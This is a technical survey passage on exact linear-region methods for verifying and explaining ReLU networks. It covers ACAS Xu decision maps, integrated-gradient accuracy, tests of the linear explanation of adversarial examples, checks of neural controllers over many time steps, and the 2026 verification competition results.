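DeepPoly, a verification method that Singh and colleagues published in 2019, bounds each score from below and above with affine functions instead of listing regions. To get these bounds, it replaces the bent graph of each neuron with two straight lines, one below the graph and one above it. Suppose a neuron's total z can lie anywhere between −1 and 3. On this range, the line z is never above ReLU(z), and the line 0.75·(z + 1) is never below it. The two lines leave a gap. At z = 0, for example, the upper line gives 0.75 although the neuron's output is 0. These gaps add up from layer to layer.

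The bounds determine the advisory at an input if the lower bound on one advisory's score is above the upper bounds on the other four. Otherwise the input stays undecided. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a slightly different test, which requires only that the same advisory have the highest score when all scores are at their lower bounds and when all are at their upper bounds. They justify it by the convexity of the output set, but the argument fails when the requirement compares scores. If one score lies between 0 and 10 and another between 1 and 11, the second is higher in both cases, yet the actual scores could be 10 and 1. If their code contains the same error, DeepPoly's maps would show some inputs as decided when the bounds don't decide them, so the error can't explain the areas that DeepPoly left undecided.

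Sotoudeh and colleagues report in the 2021 paper that DeepPoly, when applied to a whole slice at once, could not determine the advice for even one input. They therefore divided the slice into a grid of cells and ran DeepPoly on each cell separately. Each neuron's total covers a shorter range in a smaller cell, so the gaps are smaller. With 25 by 25 cells, most of the interesting part of the map was still blank. With 100 by 100, the outlines of the advisories became recognizable but were still imprecise.

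The comparison covered eight slices, one at low speed and one at high speed for each of four relative headings. The exact method found between 30,769 and 38,965 regions per slice. The table gives the range of times in seconds over the slices, from the 2019 paper and from the extended version that Sotoudeh and colleagues published in 2023.

| Method | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact regions | 10.2–13.0 | 0.09–0.12 |
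| DeepPoly, 25 × 25 cells | 8.2–9.8 | 24.9–27.8 |
| DeepPoly, 55 × 55 cells | 39.0–46.7 | 118.3–132.4 |
| DeepPoly, 100 × 100 cells | 127.5–152.5 | 389.7–436.9 |

In 2019, the exact method was 11 to 13 times faster than DeepPoly on the finest grid. DeepPoly was faster only on the coarsest grid, where it decided little. By 2023, the gap had grown to a factor of several thousand. Faster hardware does not explain this, since DeepPoly took about three times as long on the newer machine. The exact method's speedup must have come from better software or from a change in what was timed. The 2019 paper describes its times as covering the precondition sets, while the 2023 paper describes them as the time to compute the regions.

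Even the 2019 figures show that the exact method is the better choice for drawing maps, but they do not show that it is the better verifier. Sotoudeh and Thakur themselves point out that DeepPoly's designers built it for yes-or-no questions about small regions of a high-dimensional input space, such as whether any slight change to an image's pixels can alter its label. They did not build it for large regions of a low-dimensional space. DeepPoly would probably do better than the exact method on the problems it was built for, because the exact method becomes impractical beyond two dimensions. DeepPoly also allows for rounding error in its bounds, whereas SyReNN's standard output does not.

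### Beyond the slice

A map varies only two of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs, so it shows one slice of the input space, with the other three inputs fixed. A fault on one slice refutes a claim about the whole network, such as "it never turns towards an intruder behind it", but finding no faults there doesn't prove the claim for other slices. In their paper on lines, Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore suggest using the exact method to search quickly for counterexamples before starting a slower verifier that covers the full input space.

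Drawing more maps helps only to a point, because each map is exact on its own slice but leaves gaps between slices. The sampling problem therefore returns in the three fixed inputs. Taking 100 values for each of them would give a million slices. At 0.1 seconds per slice, mapping them would take about 28 hours for one network and 52 days for all 45. Sotoudeh and Thakur also looked at a second slice, with both aircraft flying 50 kilometres per hour faster, and found an out-of-place area of "strong left" there too. The pockets therefore occur at more than one choice of speeds, but two slices can't establish how widespread they are.

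### Maps of image classifiers

An image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and no two pixels are a natural choice of axes for a map. Sotoudeh and colleagues instead mapped triangles of blended images, like those in which they counted regions. In one map, the corners are three handwritten fives from MNIST, and the colours show exactly where the network's classification of the blend changes from five to another digit.

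Faults are harder to define here than in the ACAS Xu maps. A blend of three fives is a faint overlay of three drawings, and people might disagree about what it depicts. A change of colour close to a corner is worrying, because the image there is still almost one of the original drawings. In the middle of the triangle, there may be no right answer to compare the network's output with.

Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) examined images that lie on a network's decision boundary. Their tool, *SplineCam*, computes the boundary exactly, so they could draw as many of these images as they liked. For one network trained on pictures of clothes, the images on the boundary between "top" and "trouser" had features of both, which suggests that the boundary is in a reasonable place. For a network trained on digits, some of the images on the boundary between 2 and 3 were clearly threes, so the boundary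 was probably too far toward the 3 side. They also mapped the boundary of a network at several stages as it learned to tell two kinds of cat apart. The boundary hardly moved between the 50th and the 100th pass through the data, jumped by the 150th, and stayed almost still from the 200th to the 300th.

SplineCam, like SyReNN, works through a network layer by layer. SyReNN's queue version splits a polygon along one neuron's line at a time, while SplineCam draws the lines of all the layer's neurons across the polygon at once. It then computes every point where these lines cross each other or the polygon's edges, and treats the result as a graph of points joined by line segments. A search finds the shortest loop through each segment, and each loop outlines a new region. The decision boundary of a two-class network needs no separate step because it is the line where the output neuron crosses zero.

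Humayun and colleagues call SplineCam the first provably exact method for computing a network's decision boundary over a chosen region. It was not the first on two-dimensional slices, because Sotoudeh and Thakur had published exact ACAS Xu maps four years earlier. SplineCam's reference list does not include their work. What SplineCam added was mainly scale in the size of the network:

| Network | Regions found | Time |
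|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, 8,002 inputs, untrained | 132,569 | 134 seconds |
| Convolutional network for two kinds of cat, three slices | 60,455 to 119,895 | 5 to 14 minutes |
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | about 1,000 | about 7 minutes |

For the last row, Humayun and colleagues replaced VGG16's max-pooling layers with average pooling and with convolutions that skip positions, so the map describes a modified network. It also contains few regions for the time spent, presumably because computing with the large weight matrices took most of that time. They ran their experiments on a machine with eight graphics processors, while SyReNN's published times are for smaller networks, different slices and a single graphics processor, so we can't use these times to rank the two tools.

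Humayun and colleagues also tested how much the choice of slice matters. They placed 20 randomly oriented squares around each of five training images and compared the regions of VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16. The average region size varied at least ten times less between squares than individual region sizes varied within a square. They suggest that one slice may be enough to characterize the regions around an image. The evidence is weak, because an average over many regions always varies less than the regions themselves. Even if they are right about the typical size of regions, a dangerous pocket of the kind found in ACAS Xu could still appear on one square and on none of the other nineteen.

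A year later, *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), a survey of this geometric approach, still listed extending SplineCam efficiently to slices of more than two dimensions as future research. Work on recovering a network's affine pieces has continued, for instance in *AffineLens* (2026).

Exact tools have not replaced sampling either. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) compares networks trained in different ways on a toy problem with only two inputs. It maps their regions by recording the activation pattern at each point of a uniform grid, which it describes as an approximation. This may be good enough for comparing average region sizes, but it misses any region that falls between the grid points, as happened with the strong-left pocket.

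## Exact measurements along a line: feature attribution and adversarial examples

A map of a network's decisions covers two dimensions of the input space, which suits ACAS Xu better than an image classifier with thousands of inputs. But some questions about image classifiers concern only the inputs on a single line, which the exact method can analyze in full. In their 2019 paper on lines, Sotoudeh and Thakur used it to measure the error of a popular method for scoring how much each pixel contributed to a classification, and to test an assumption about why tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it.

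### Integrated gradients

Feature attribution scores each input of a network by how much it contributed to a particular output. One possible score is the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each input changes on its own. For an affine function, these rates are the inputs' constant coefficients. But the gradient at a single point can mislead, because the output may have levelled off there. For example, the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the whole rise is due to x, the only input.

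Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed adding up the gradient along a straight line instead. The line starts at a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and ends at the input to be explained. The integrated gradient for feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the network's output, x the input and x′ the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average rate at which feature i affects the output along the way, and the score is this average times the total change in the feature.

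The feature scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They consider it especially desirable when the output is a quantity, such as an insurance premium estimated from someone's credit record. The scores then divide the difference between that person's premium and the premium at the baseline among the features.

### From an integral to a sum

For a ReLU network, the integral reduces to a finite sum. No neuron switches on or off between consecutive ExactLine cuts, so the network is affine there and its gradient is constant. Each piece contributes the change in feature i across it, times the gradient with respect to that feature at any point inside. Sotoudeh and Thakur use the midpoint.

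A user of the PyTorch forum asked in *Manually calculating integrated gradient* how to work out the scores by hand for a toy network from the 2017 paper:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (3, 1). A fraction α of the way along the line from the baseline to the input, the point is (3α, α) and the outer neuron's total is 3α − 1 − α = 2α − 1. The neuron switches on at α = 1/2, so the line has two pieces.

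| Piece | Change in x₁ and x₂ | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (1.5, 0.5) to (3, 1) | 1.5, 0.5 | 1, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 |

The scores are 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1, the output at (3, 1) minus the output at (0, 0). Multiplying the gradient at the input by the changes in the features would give 3 and −1, which add up to 2.

The calculation needs the gradient to be constant on each piece, but the definition of the representation only guarantees that the output is linear there. For example, the network ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂ − 1) outputs zero everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (3, 3), so a list with a single piece would be valid. However, the gradient is (0, 0) up to the point (1, 1) and (1, −1) after it, so the correct scores are 2 and −2. Using one piece and the gradient at its midpoint would give 3 and −3. ExactLine avoids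 this error because it cuts the line at (1, 1) even though the output does not bend there, but merging such pieces afterwards would reintroduce it.

The output must also be piecewise-linear. Many classifiers end with softmax, a curved function that turns scores into probabilities, so the finite sum applies only to the scores before softmax. The *Integrated Gradients* documentation page for Xplique, an attribution library, recommends explaining those scores in any case. The Keras tutorial *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients* (Nain, 2020) explains the softmax output instead.

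### The error of the usual estimate

Earlier software estimated the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points, starting with the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended choosing m large enough for the scores to add up to approximately F(x) − F(x′), the total that completeness requires. In practice m ranged from 20 to 1,000.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this procedure on the three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks in which they had counted regions. They computed the exact scores for every test image against a black baseline and compared them with the estimate at the recommended m. The mean relative error was about 25 percent for the small network, 24 percent for the medium one and 45 percent for the large one. They do not report how many samples the recommendation led to, how closely they required the scores to add up, or how they averaged the errors. If they averaged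 over pixels, pixels with scores near zero could have inflated the mean.

In another experiment, they increased the number of samples until the estimate came within 5 percent of the exact scores. They also required it to stay there for up to five more samples, because some sample counts give an accurate estimate by luck. In the toy network, for example, nine samples give an error of 11 percent and ten give 20 percent.

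They compared three sampling rules. The left sum, which was the usual choice, takes the gradient at the start of each interval between samples and applies it to the whole interval. The right sum uses the gradient at the end, and the trapezoidal rule averages the two.

| Network | Error at recommended m | Pieces on the line | Left sum | Right sum | Trapezoidal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
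| Medium | 24.05% | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 45.34% | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

The last three columns give the average number of samples needed. They leave out images that needed more than 1,000, so the true averages are higher. The trapezoidal rule needed 33, 39 and 17 percent fewer samples than the left sum. If the gradient jumps just after the start of an interval, the left sum uses the wrong gradient for almost the whole interval, while the trapezoidal rule gets only half of it wrong. If the jump comes just before the end, the left sum is nearly exact and the trapezoidal rule is off by half. The trapezoidal rule was less accurate for some images on each of the three networks.

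Together, the two experiments suggest that the main problem was the method of choosing m. Sampling itself works well, since a few hundred samples usually replace thousands of pieces. But the completeness check tests only a single total, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 scores, and errors in opposite directions cancel. The scores 3 and −3 in the example above are each off by 50 percent, but they pass the check because their total is exactly right. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) repeats the original advice that 20 to 300 steps bring the integral within 5 percent. All three averages for the left sum fall in this range, but well above 20.

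The exact scores are practical to compute for small networks. In a later timing test by Sotoudeh and colleagues, cutting up 100 lines took 21, 183 and 616 seconds for the three networks, or about 0.2 to 6 seconds per line. These times exclude computing a gradient for every piece. For larger networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend using the exact scores on a test set to find how many samples are enough, and then sampling with the trapezoidal rule.

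### What the software does now

Sotoudeh and colleagues write that the official implementation of integrated gradients adopted the trapezoidal rule because of this finding. The claim is plausible, because the 2019 paper thanks Sundararajan, a contributor to the official repository, for feedback. But there is little independent evidence for it, and the repository's description, by Dhamdhere, Mudrakarta and colleagues in *Integrated Gradients*, does not mention a sampling rule.

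Other software uses better rules than the left sum. Xplique uses the trapezoidal rule, and the stated reasons are accuracy and performance. The Keras tutorial, whose source file appears as CoCalc's *integrated gradients*, also uses this rule. Captum, a PyTorch library, offers five rules and by default takes 50 steps with Gauss-Legendre quadrature, according to its documentation page, *Integrated Gradients*. Gauss-Legendre quadrature spaces and weights the samples to be very accurate for smooth functions, but the gradient of a ReLU network changes in jumps, so 50 steps may be too few for some networks. Captum can also report how far the scores are from adding up correctly, as a proxy for their accuracy, but this is the same check that proved too weak in 2019.

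### Whether the scores answer the right question

An exact calculation removes the sampling error, but integrated gradients could still be a poor measure of importance because the result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being black. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* calls the choice of baseline an open research question.

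Using a straight path is also a choice, and with a black baseline the path passes through darkened versions of the image, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Salek and Enguehard argued in 2025 that straight paths can produce flawed attributions, and proposed a model-dependent measure of distance in the input space. ExactLine does not apply directly to curved paths, although it could handle a chain of short straight segments.

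Defenders of integrated gradients appeal to axioms, requirements that any reasonable attribution should meet. One, sensitivity, requires a nonzero score for a feature if changing that feature alone changes the output. Another, implementation invariance, requires equal scores for two networks that compute the same function. Other researchers found counterexamples to the first claims that such axioms allow only one method. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repairs the argument with four sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. It also proves that the scores for networks with ReLU and max functions, which have corners, agree with those for smooth approximations of the networks. The forum post *Interpretability* makes the weaker claim that four standard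 requirements single out the wider family of methods that integrate along some path.

These proofs apply to the exact scores, and sampled scores need not satisfy the axioms. Computing the scores exactly therefore means that the axiomatic justification applies to the numbers an engineer sees, but it doesn't show whether the axioms capture what the engineer means by importance.

### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

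An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people notice no difference, but the network misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2015 that such examples exist because networks are too linear. Suppose a score is affine around an image, with a multiplier for each pixel value. Moving every value by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its multiplier, changes the score by ε times the sum of the multipliers' sizes. With 3,072 values, multipliers of size 0.01 and ε = 0.03, the score changes by 0.92. If each value moves up or down at random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by only about 0.017.

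The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) builds an adversarial example by computing the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and moving each pixel value up or down by ε, according to the gradient's sign, to increase the loss.

Sotoudeh and Thakur took the explanation to assume that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. To test this, they drew lines from test images to their FGSM versions and counted the pieces per unit of length. A line inside one region would have a single piece. For comparison, they drew lines of the same length in random directions. For one photograph of a bird, they found 213 pieces per unit towards the FGSM version, which the network classified as a cat. They found 129 in a random direction, and the label did not change.

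The next table gives the median ratio of the density in the FGSM direction to the density in a random direction, with the interquartile range across lines in brackets. DiffAI and PGD both train networks to resist adversarial examples. DiffAI uses bounds on the outputs that a whole neighbourhood of inputs can produce, while PGD uses adversarial examples found by repeated small gradient steps.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
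|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.36 (0.99–1.76) | 1.78 (1.60–2.02) |
| DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92–1.38) | 1.67 (1.47–2.03) |
| PGD | 1.22 (0.97–1.51) | 1.84 (1.65–2.10) |

On CIFAR-10, the adversarial direction was clearly less linear than a random one. On MNIST, the difference was smaller, and there was none for at least a quarter of the lines.

Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the same-region assumption is stronger than necessary. The explanation could still hold across many small regions if the gradient stayed about the same from one to the next. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, weighted by the length of each piece. The average difference exceeded 250 percent.

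This refutes the literal premise for the networks tested and counts against the weaker one, but it does not refute the whole explanation. The argument requires only that the small changes keep adding up along the line. A gradient with 3,072 components can change a lot in directions unrelated to the step while the score keeps changing at a similar rate along it. A more direct test would compare the actual change in the score with the change predicted by the gradient at the image. ExactLine provides everything needed for this comparison, but the paper does not report it. FGSM also often succeeds using only the gradient at the starting point, so that gradient must carry some information about the network's behavior further along the line.

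The explanation had critics before this test, including Tanay and Griffin in 2016. The meta-review that recommended Sotoudeh and Thakur's paper for the NeurIPS 2019 conference mentions concerns about the significance of the approach, but notes clear potential for future use.

### Robust training and the density of regions

From the same counts, Sotoudeh and Thakur unexpectedly found that networks trained with DiffAI had far fewer pieces than normally trained ones. The table gives the median density of the normal network divided by that of the DiffAI-trained one, so a number above 1 means the DiffAI-trained network was more linear.

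| Comparison | Direction | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal / DiffAI | FGSM | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Normal / DiffAI | Random | 2.50 | 3.43 |
| Normal / PGD | FGSM | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Normal / PGD | Random | 0.80 | 1.51 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that adversarial training tends to make networks more linear. Their measurements support this for DiffAI training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but for PGD training only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the PGD-trained network typically had more linear pieces than the normally trained one.

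DiffAI's training method probably explains the large effect. Its bounds, like DeepPoly's, are loose mainly because of neurons that might be either on or off, so training that rewards tight bounds favours neurons that are stable near the training images. Fewer regions could then be a by-product of the training method rather than the cause of robustness. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether either causes the other or a third factor causes both.

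Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk later tracked the density of regions during training in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why* (2024). They estimated it from the number of neurons that switch in a small neighbourhood of each example, which takes much less computation than listing the regions. They found that, late in training, the regions of image classifiers move away from the training examples and gather near the decision boundary. The networks became more robust to adversarial examples at this stage, long after they had fitted the training data. This again links robustness to having few regions around the data, this time within a single training run, but it still doesn't establish which causes which.

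## Checking neural controllers over many time steps

A network that controls a machine repeatedly reads the machine's state and outputs an action, which helps determine the next state it reads. Small errors can build up over many steps until the machine leaves its safe range, so checking each action separately is not enough. In their 2019 paper on the representation, Sotoudeh and Thakur used the list of linear regions to check whole sequences of steps for three small controllers.

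### The strongest postcondition

A weakest precondition is the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs, whereas a strongest postcondition is the exact set of outputs that the network can produce from a given set of inputs. An over-approximation of the strongest postcondition may include unsafe outputs that never occur, so a check that uses one can raise a false alarm.

The network maps each linear region onto the smallest convex shape that contains the outputs at the region's corners, by the argument behind the corner rule. The union of these shapes over all regions is the strongest postcondition. This union may not be convex, so drawing one convex shape around it could add outputs that the network can't produce.

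As an invented example, take a machine whose state is a single number x, which should stay near zero. Without control, x grows by half at every step. The controller subtracts g(2x), where g(z) = min(max(z, −1), 1) is a function called hard tanh, so the next state is

T(x) = 1.5x − g(2x).

If the machine starts anywhere between −0.8 and 0.8, there are three regions.

| Region | Formula | Next state at the two corners |
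|---|---|---|
| −0.8 to −0.5 | 1.5x + 1 | −0.2 and 0.25 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5x | 0.25 and −0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.5x − 1 | −0.25 and 0.2 |

Together, the three images cover exactly the interval from −0.25 to 0.25, which is the strongest postcondition.

### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking checks whether any allowed starting state can reach an unsafe state within K steps. With strongest postconditions, this takes a simple loop. Each iteration computes the set of states reachable in one step from the current set, checks it for unsafe states, and uses it as the input to the next iteration, up to K steps.

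A check can miss a failure if K is too small. Suppose the invented machine may start anywhere between −2.1 and 2.1, and states beyond 2.5 in either direction are unsafe. From 2.1, it moves to 2.15, 2.225, 2.3375 and then 2.50625, so a check with K = 4 finds the failure but a check with K = 3 does not.

Sometimes a bounded check proves safety for all time. If the machine starts between −0.8 and 0.8, it is between −0.25 and 0.25 one step later. These states are all allowed starting states, so every later state also lies between −0.25 and 0.25. The same reasoning works if the reachable set first falls back inside the start set after k steps, provided all the sets up to then are safe. The states reachable after k + 1 steps are then among those reachable after one step, those after k + 2 steps are among those after two, and so on.

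### The inverted pendulum

Sotoudeh and Thakur took their controllers from a 2019 paper by Zhu and colleagues. One of them balances an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps it upright. The network takes the rod's state, which is its angle and angular speed, and outputs the angular acceleration for the motor to apply. A physics model then computes the state at the next time step as an affine function of the current state and the acceleration, so the network and the model together form one piecewise-linear function T from states to states.

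The rod may start with an angle and speed each between −0.35 and 0.35, and it is safe while both stay between −0.5 and 0.5. If the angle is in radians, 0.5 is about 29 degrees from upright. The paper also describes the unsafe states as those where the rod dips below the horizontal or moves too fast, but the numerical limit on the angle is much stricter than the horizontal.

The start set is a square, so it can serve as a two-dimensional input slice. T maps each linear region in the square to a polygon of next states (or to a segment or point, if T flattens the region). These polygons lie in the same plane of angles and speeds, so they can be the input slices for the next time step. The check repeats the following steps.

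1. Cut each polygon of current states along the boundaries of the linear regions.
2. Apply T to the corners of every piece, which gives the polygons of next states.
3. Check whether all the new corners are inside the safe square. This is enough because the square is convex.
4. If a corner is outside, report a violation. Otherwise, continue with the new polygons.

The program can compute the network's regions on the safe square once and reuse them at every step, because every reachable state is inside that square as long as no violation has occurred. It can also drop any state that an earlier step already reached, because that state's successors are already covered.

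Before the experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur also removed states from the start set if the machine was certain to be back in the set one step later, whatever action the network chose within its output limits. This doesn't hide any failures, because if a removed state led to a failure after ten steps, the state one step later would be an allowed starting state that led to the same failure after nine.

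### Exact sets against Reluplex

They compared this method with Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017. Such a solver takes a list of conditions and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that no such values exist. To check a network, one uses the solver to search for an allowed input that leads to a forbidden output.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. It gives each neuron two variables, one for the total z and one for the output y, without at first requiring that y = max(0, z). The simplex method finds values that satisfy the linear conditions, and Reluplex then repairs the neurons that violate this equation. If a neuron still violates it after these repairs, Reluplex checks the cases "on" and "off" separately. With n neurons, this could lead to 2ⁿ cases, but Katz and colleagues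 found that many neurons never need to be split into cases. They used Reluplex to prove, for example, that the ACAS Xu networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

Each method had one hour per controller.

| Controller | Steps with exact sets | Steps with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51 (violation found) | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

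The pendulum run ended after about 30 minutes because the exact method found a starting state from which the pendulum becomes unsafe at step 51. Checking only the first 50 steps would have revealed no problem.

Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute the gap mainly to reuse. The exact method keeps the set reachable after step 50, so it needs only one more application of T to reach step 51. Reluplex cannot store such a set. To check step 51, it must analyse 51 copies of the network connected in a row, and it must start again for each number of steps. Checking every step up to 51 therefore means analysing 1 + 2 + … + 51 = 1,326 copies. Reluplex also requires convex sets, but the states outside the safe square form a set with a hole in it, so someone must first divide them into convex parts, such as "angle above 0.5" and "speed below −0.5".

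Even with reuse, each step still takes computation, since it can cut the polygons into more pieces. This is probably why the satellite check got no further than 13 steps.

### Limits of the experiment

All three controllers have two-dimensional states because the algorithm is practical only on two-dimensional slices. A full model of a quadcopter's motion needs about twelve state variables, so this test uses a greatly simplified quadcopter.

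The model of the physics must also be affine. Gravity pulls on a real pendulum in proportion to the sine of its angle, but an affine model presumably uses the angle itself. At 0.5 radians the sine is 0.479, so using the angle overstates the pull by about 4 percent, and these errors can add up over 51 steps. The model also gives the state only at each time step, so the check doesn't cover what happens between steps.

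Finally, the original networks used tanh, a smooth curve that the exact method can't handle. Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced it with hard tanh, which has the same limits of −1 and 1 but reaches them sooner. For an input of 1, tanh gives 0.76 and hard tanh gives 1. The results therefore apply to the altered controllers. Running the original network from the starting state found by the check would show whether it fails there too, but would not prove it safe from every other starting state.

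The comparison shows that exact sets work much better than Reluplex for this kind of repeated question. But it provides little evidence about newer verifiers, most of which work differently.

### Why verification is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm can answer all such questions quickly unless fast algorithms also exist for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, credits the NP-completeness result both to Katz and colleagues and to Sälzer and Lange.

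One of these problems is to find values for true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "a or b or c". A network can encode this problem using 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 if all three variables are false, which means the clause fails, and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per clause, the outputs sum to zero exactly when every clause holds. A few more neurons can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Any verifier that could quickly find an input with the right output, or prove that none exists, would also solve the original problem quickly.

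Checking a proposed activation pattern is comparatively easy. The network is an affine function on the inputs that produce the pattern, so finding one that violates the requirement is a linear optimization problem, for which fast algorithms exist. The overall search is hard because there may be a huge number of patterns to try.

Wurm reports a result by Soltanalian that even if every weight in a network receives a small random change, no verifier that always gives the correct answer can be fast on average, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. This suggests that specially constructed networks are not the only ones that are hard to verify, although a little noise in the weights removed most of the teeth from the sawtooth network described earlier.

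Verification is harder when the weights themselves are uncertain. Radiation or a memory fault could change a weight after deployment, and an engineer may want to know whether any change within given limits could make the network unsafe. Wurm proves that this question is hard even for networks without activation functions, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed. The difficulty arises because unknown weights in successive layers multiply each other.

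### Exact sets in more dimensions

Exact reachable sets can be computed beyond two dimensions, but this requires another way to store polytopes. A star set describes a polytope as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed direction vectors, with linear inequalities that limit the weights. An affine layer changes only the centre and the directions, so it takes one matrix multiplication. Cutting the polytope adds one inequality. Star sets combine the main advantages of storing corners and storing inequalities, but checking whether a neuron switches inside the set usually requires solving an optimization problem. Facet-vertex methods instead store the corners and record which faces each one lies on.

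The tools nnenum and NNV both use star sets. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, NNV can compute the complete set of inputs that violate a requirement, which is a weakest precondition in more than two dimensions. But in the competition, it first tried to find a counterexample by running the network on samples, then tried two over-approximations, and computed exact sets only if those were too loose. This order makes sense because neither way of storing polytopes reduces the number of linear regions.

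### Bounding and splitting

The leading verifiers list regions only when necessary. They first compute bounds on the outputs over the whole input set, using straight lines above and below each neuron's graph, as DeepPoly does. If these bounds are too loose to prove the requirement, the verifier splits the problem in two and computes new bounds for each half, a method called branch and bound.

The verifier can split the input set, or it can split one neuron into its "on" and "off" cases. Treating those cases separately removes the gap between the neuron's upper and lower lines. In the worst case, the verifier has to split every neuron that can switch. Each case then has one activation pattern, and the work is about the same as listing the regions. Usually the bounds settle a case much earlier, so the verifier can handle many regions at once.

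The best-known of these tools is α,β-CROWN, which runs the bound calculations for many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. For an uncertain neuron, any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 never goes above the ReLU graph, so the tool uses gradient steps to find the slopes that give the tightest final bound. It also handles tanh and transformer attention layers, since lines can bound curves too.

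### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020 and tests verifiers on shared problems, each with a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The organizers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each set of problems scored 100. The table shows the top five tools and nnenum, which came eleventh.

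| Tool | Score | Requirements proven | Violations found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

The last column also includes violations reported without a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in 2025, the best tools compute linear bounds on graphics processors and combine them with branch and bound. The low rank of nnenum is weaker evidence against star sets than it appears, because the tool was entered in only 13 sets of problems, against 25 for Vibecheck, and ran without a graphics processor. Before scaling, it earned 13,780 points for correct answers and lost 8,700 for 58 incorrect results.

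Verification tools have improved considerably since Reluplex. The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 such checks. But even the best tools still can't reach an answer for some image classifiers. For a new set of problems, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six networks trained to be robust, with 10,000 images each, to check whether any small change to the pixels could alter the label. After 1,000 seconds per image, the tool had reached no answer for 2,994 of the 60,000 images. For one network, it reached no answer on 14 percent of the images.

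Rounding also remains a problem. In 2025, the organizers found that the same counterexample could violate a requirement on one machine and satisfy it on another. The 2026 rules therefore count a counterexample against tools that reported no violation only if it violates the exact requirement when run in a fixed software environment. A counterexample that misses the output condition by at most 0.0001 still earns points for the tool that found it. There is no comparable check for reports that no violation exists. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for such reports as a long-term goal.

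### Control loops today

Most VNN-COMP problems concern a single pass through a network. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate event that deals with the kind of loop Sotoudeh and Thakur studied. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) worked on 12 problems, and the organizers chose not to rank them. Differential equations, often nonlinear, describe the physics, and the tools follow the state through continuous time instead of checking it only at separate moments.

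In one problem, a network controls a car's acceleration, and the car ahead suddenly brakes. The tools must show that the cars stay a safe distance apart for five seconds, with the network acting every 0.1 seconds. The system has six state variables, three for each car, and its equations include air drag, which grows with the square of the speed. This problem is well beyond the 2019 method. The tools handle it by over-approximating both the network and the physics, so they can prove safety, but an overlap with the unsafe states may be a false alarm. CORA therefore starts with random simulations, and if one violates the requirement, it confirms the violation with a rigorous calculation.

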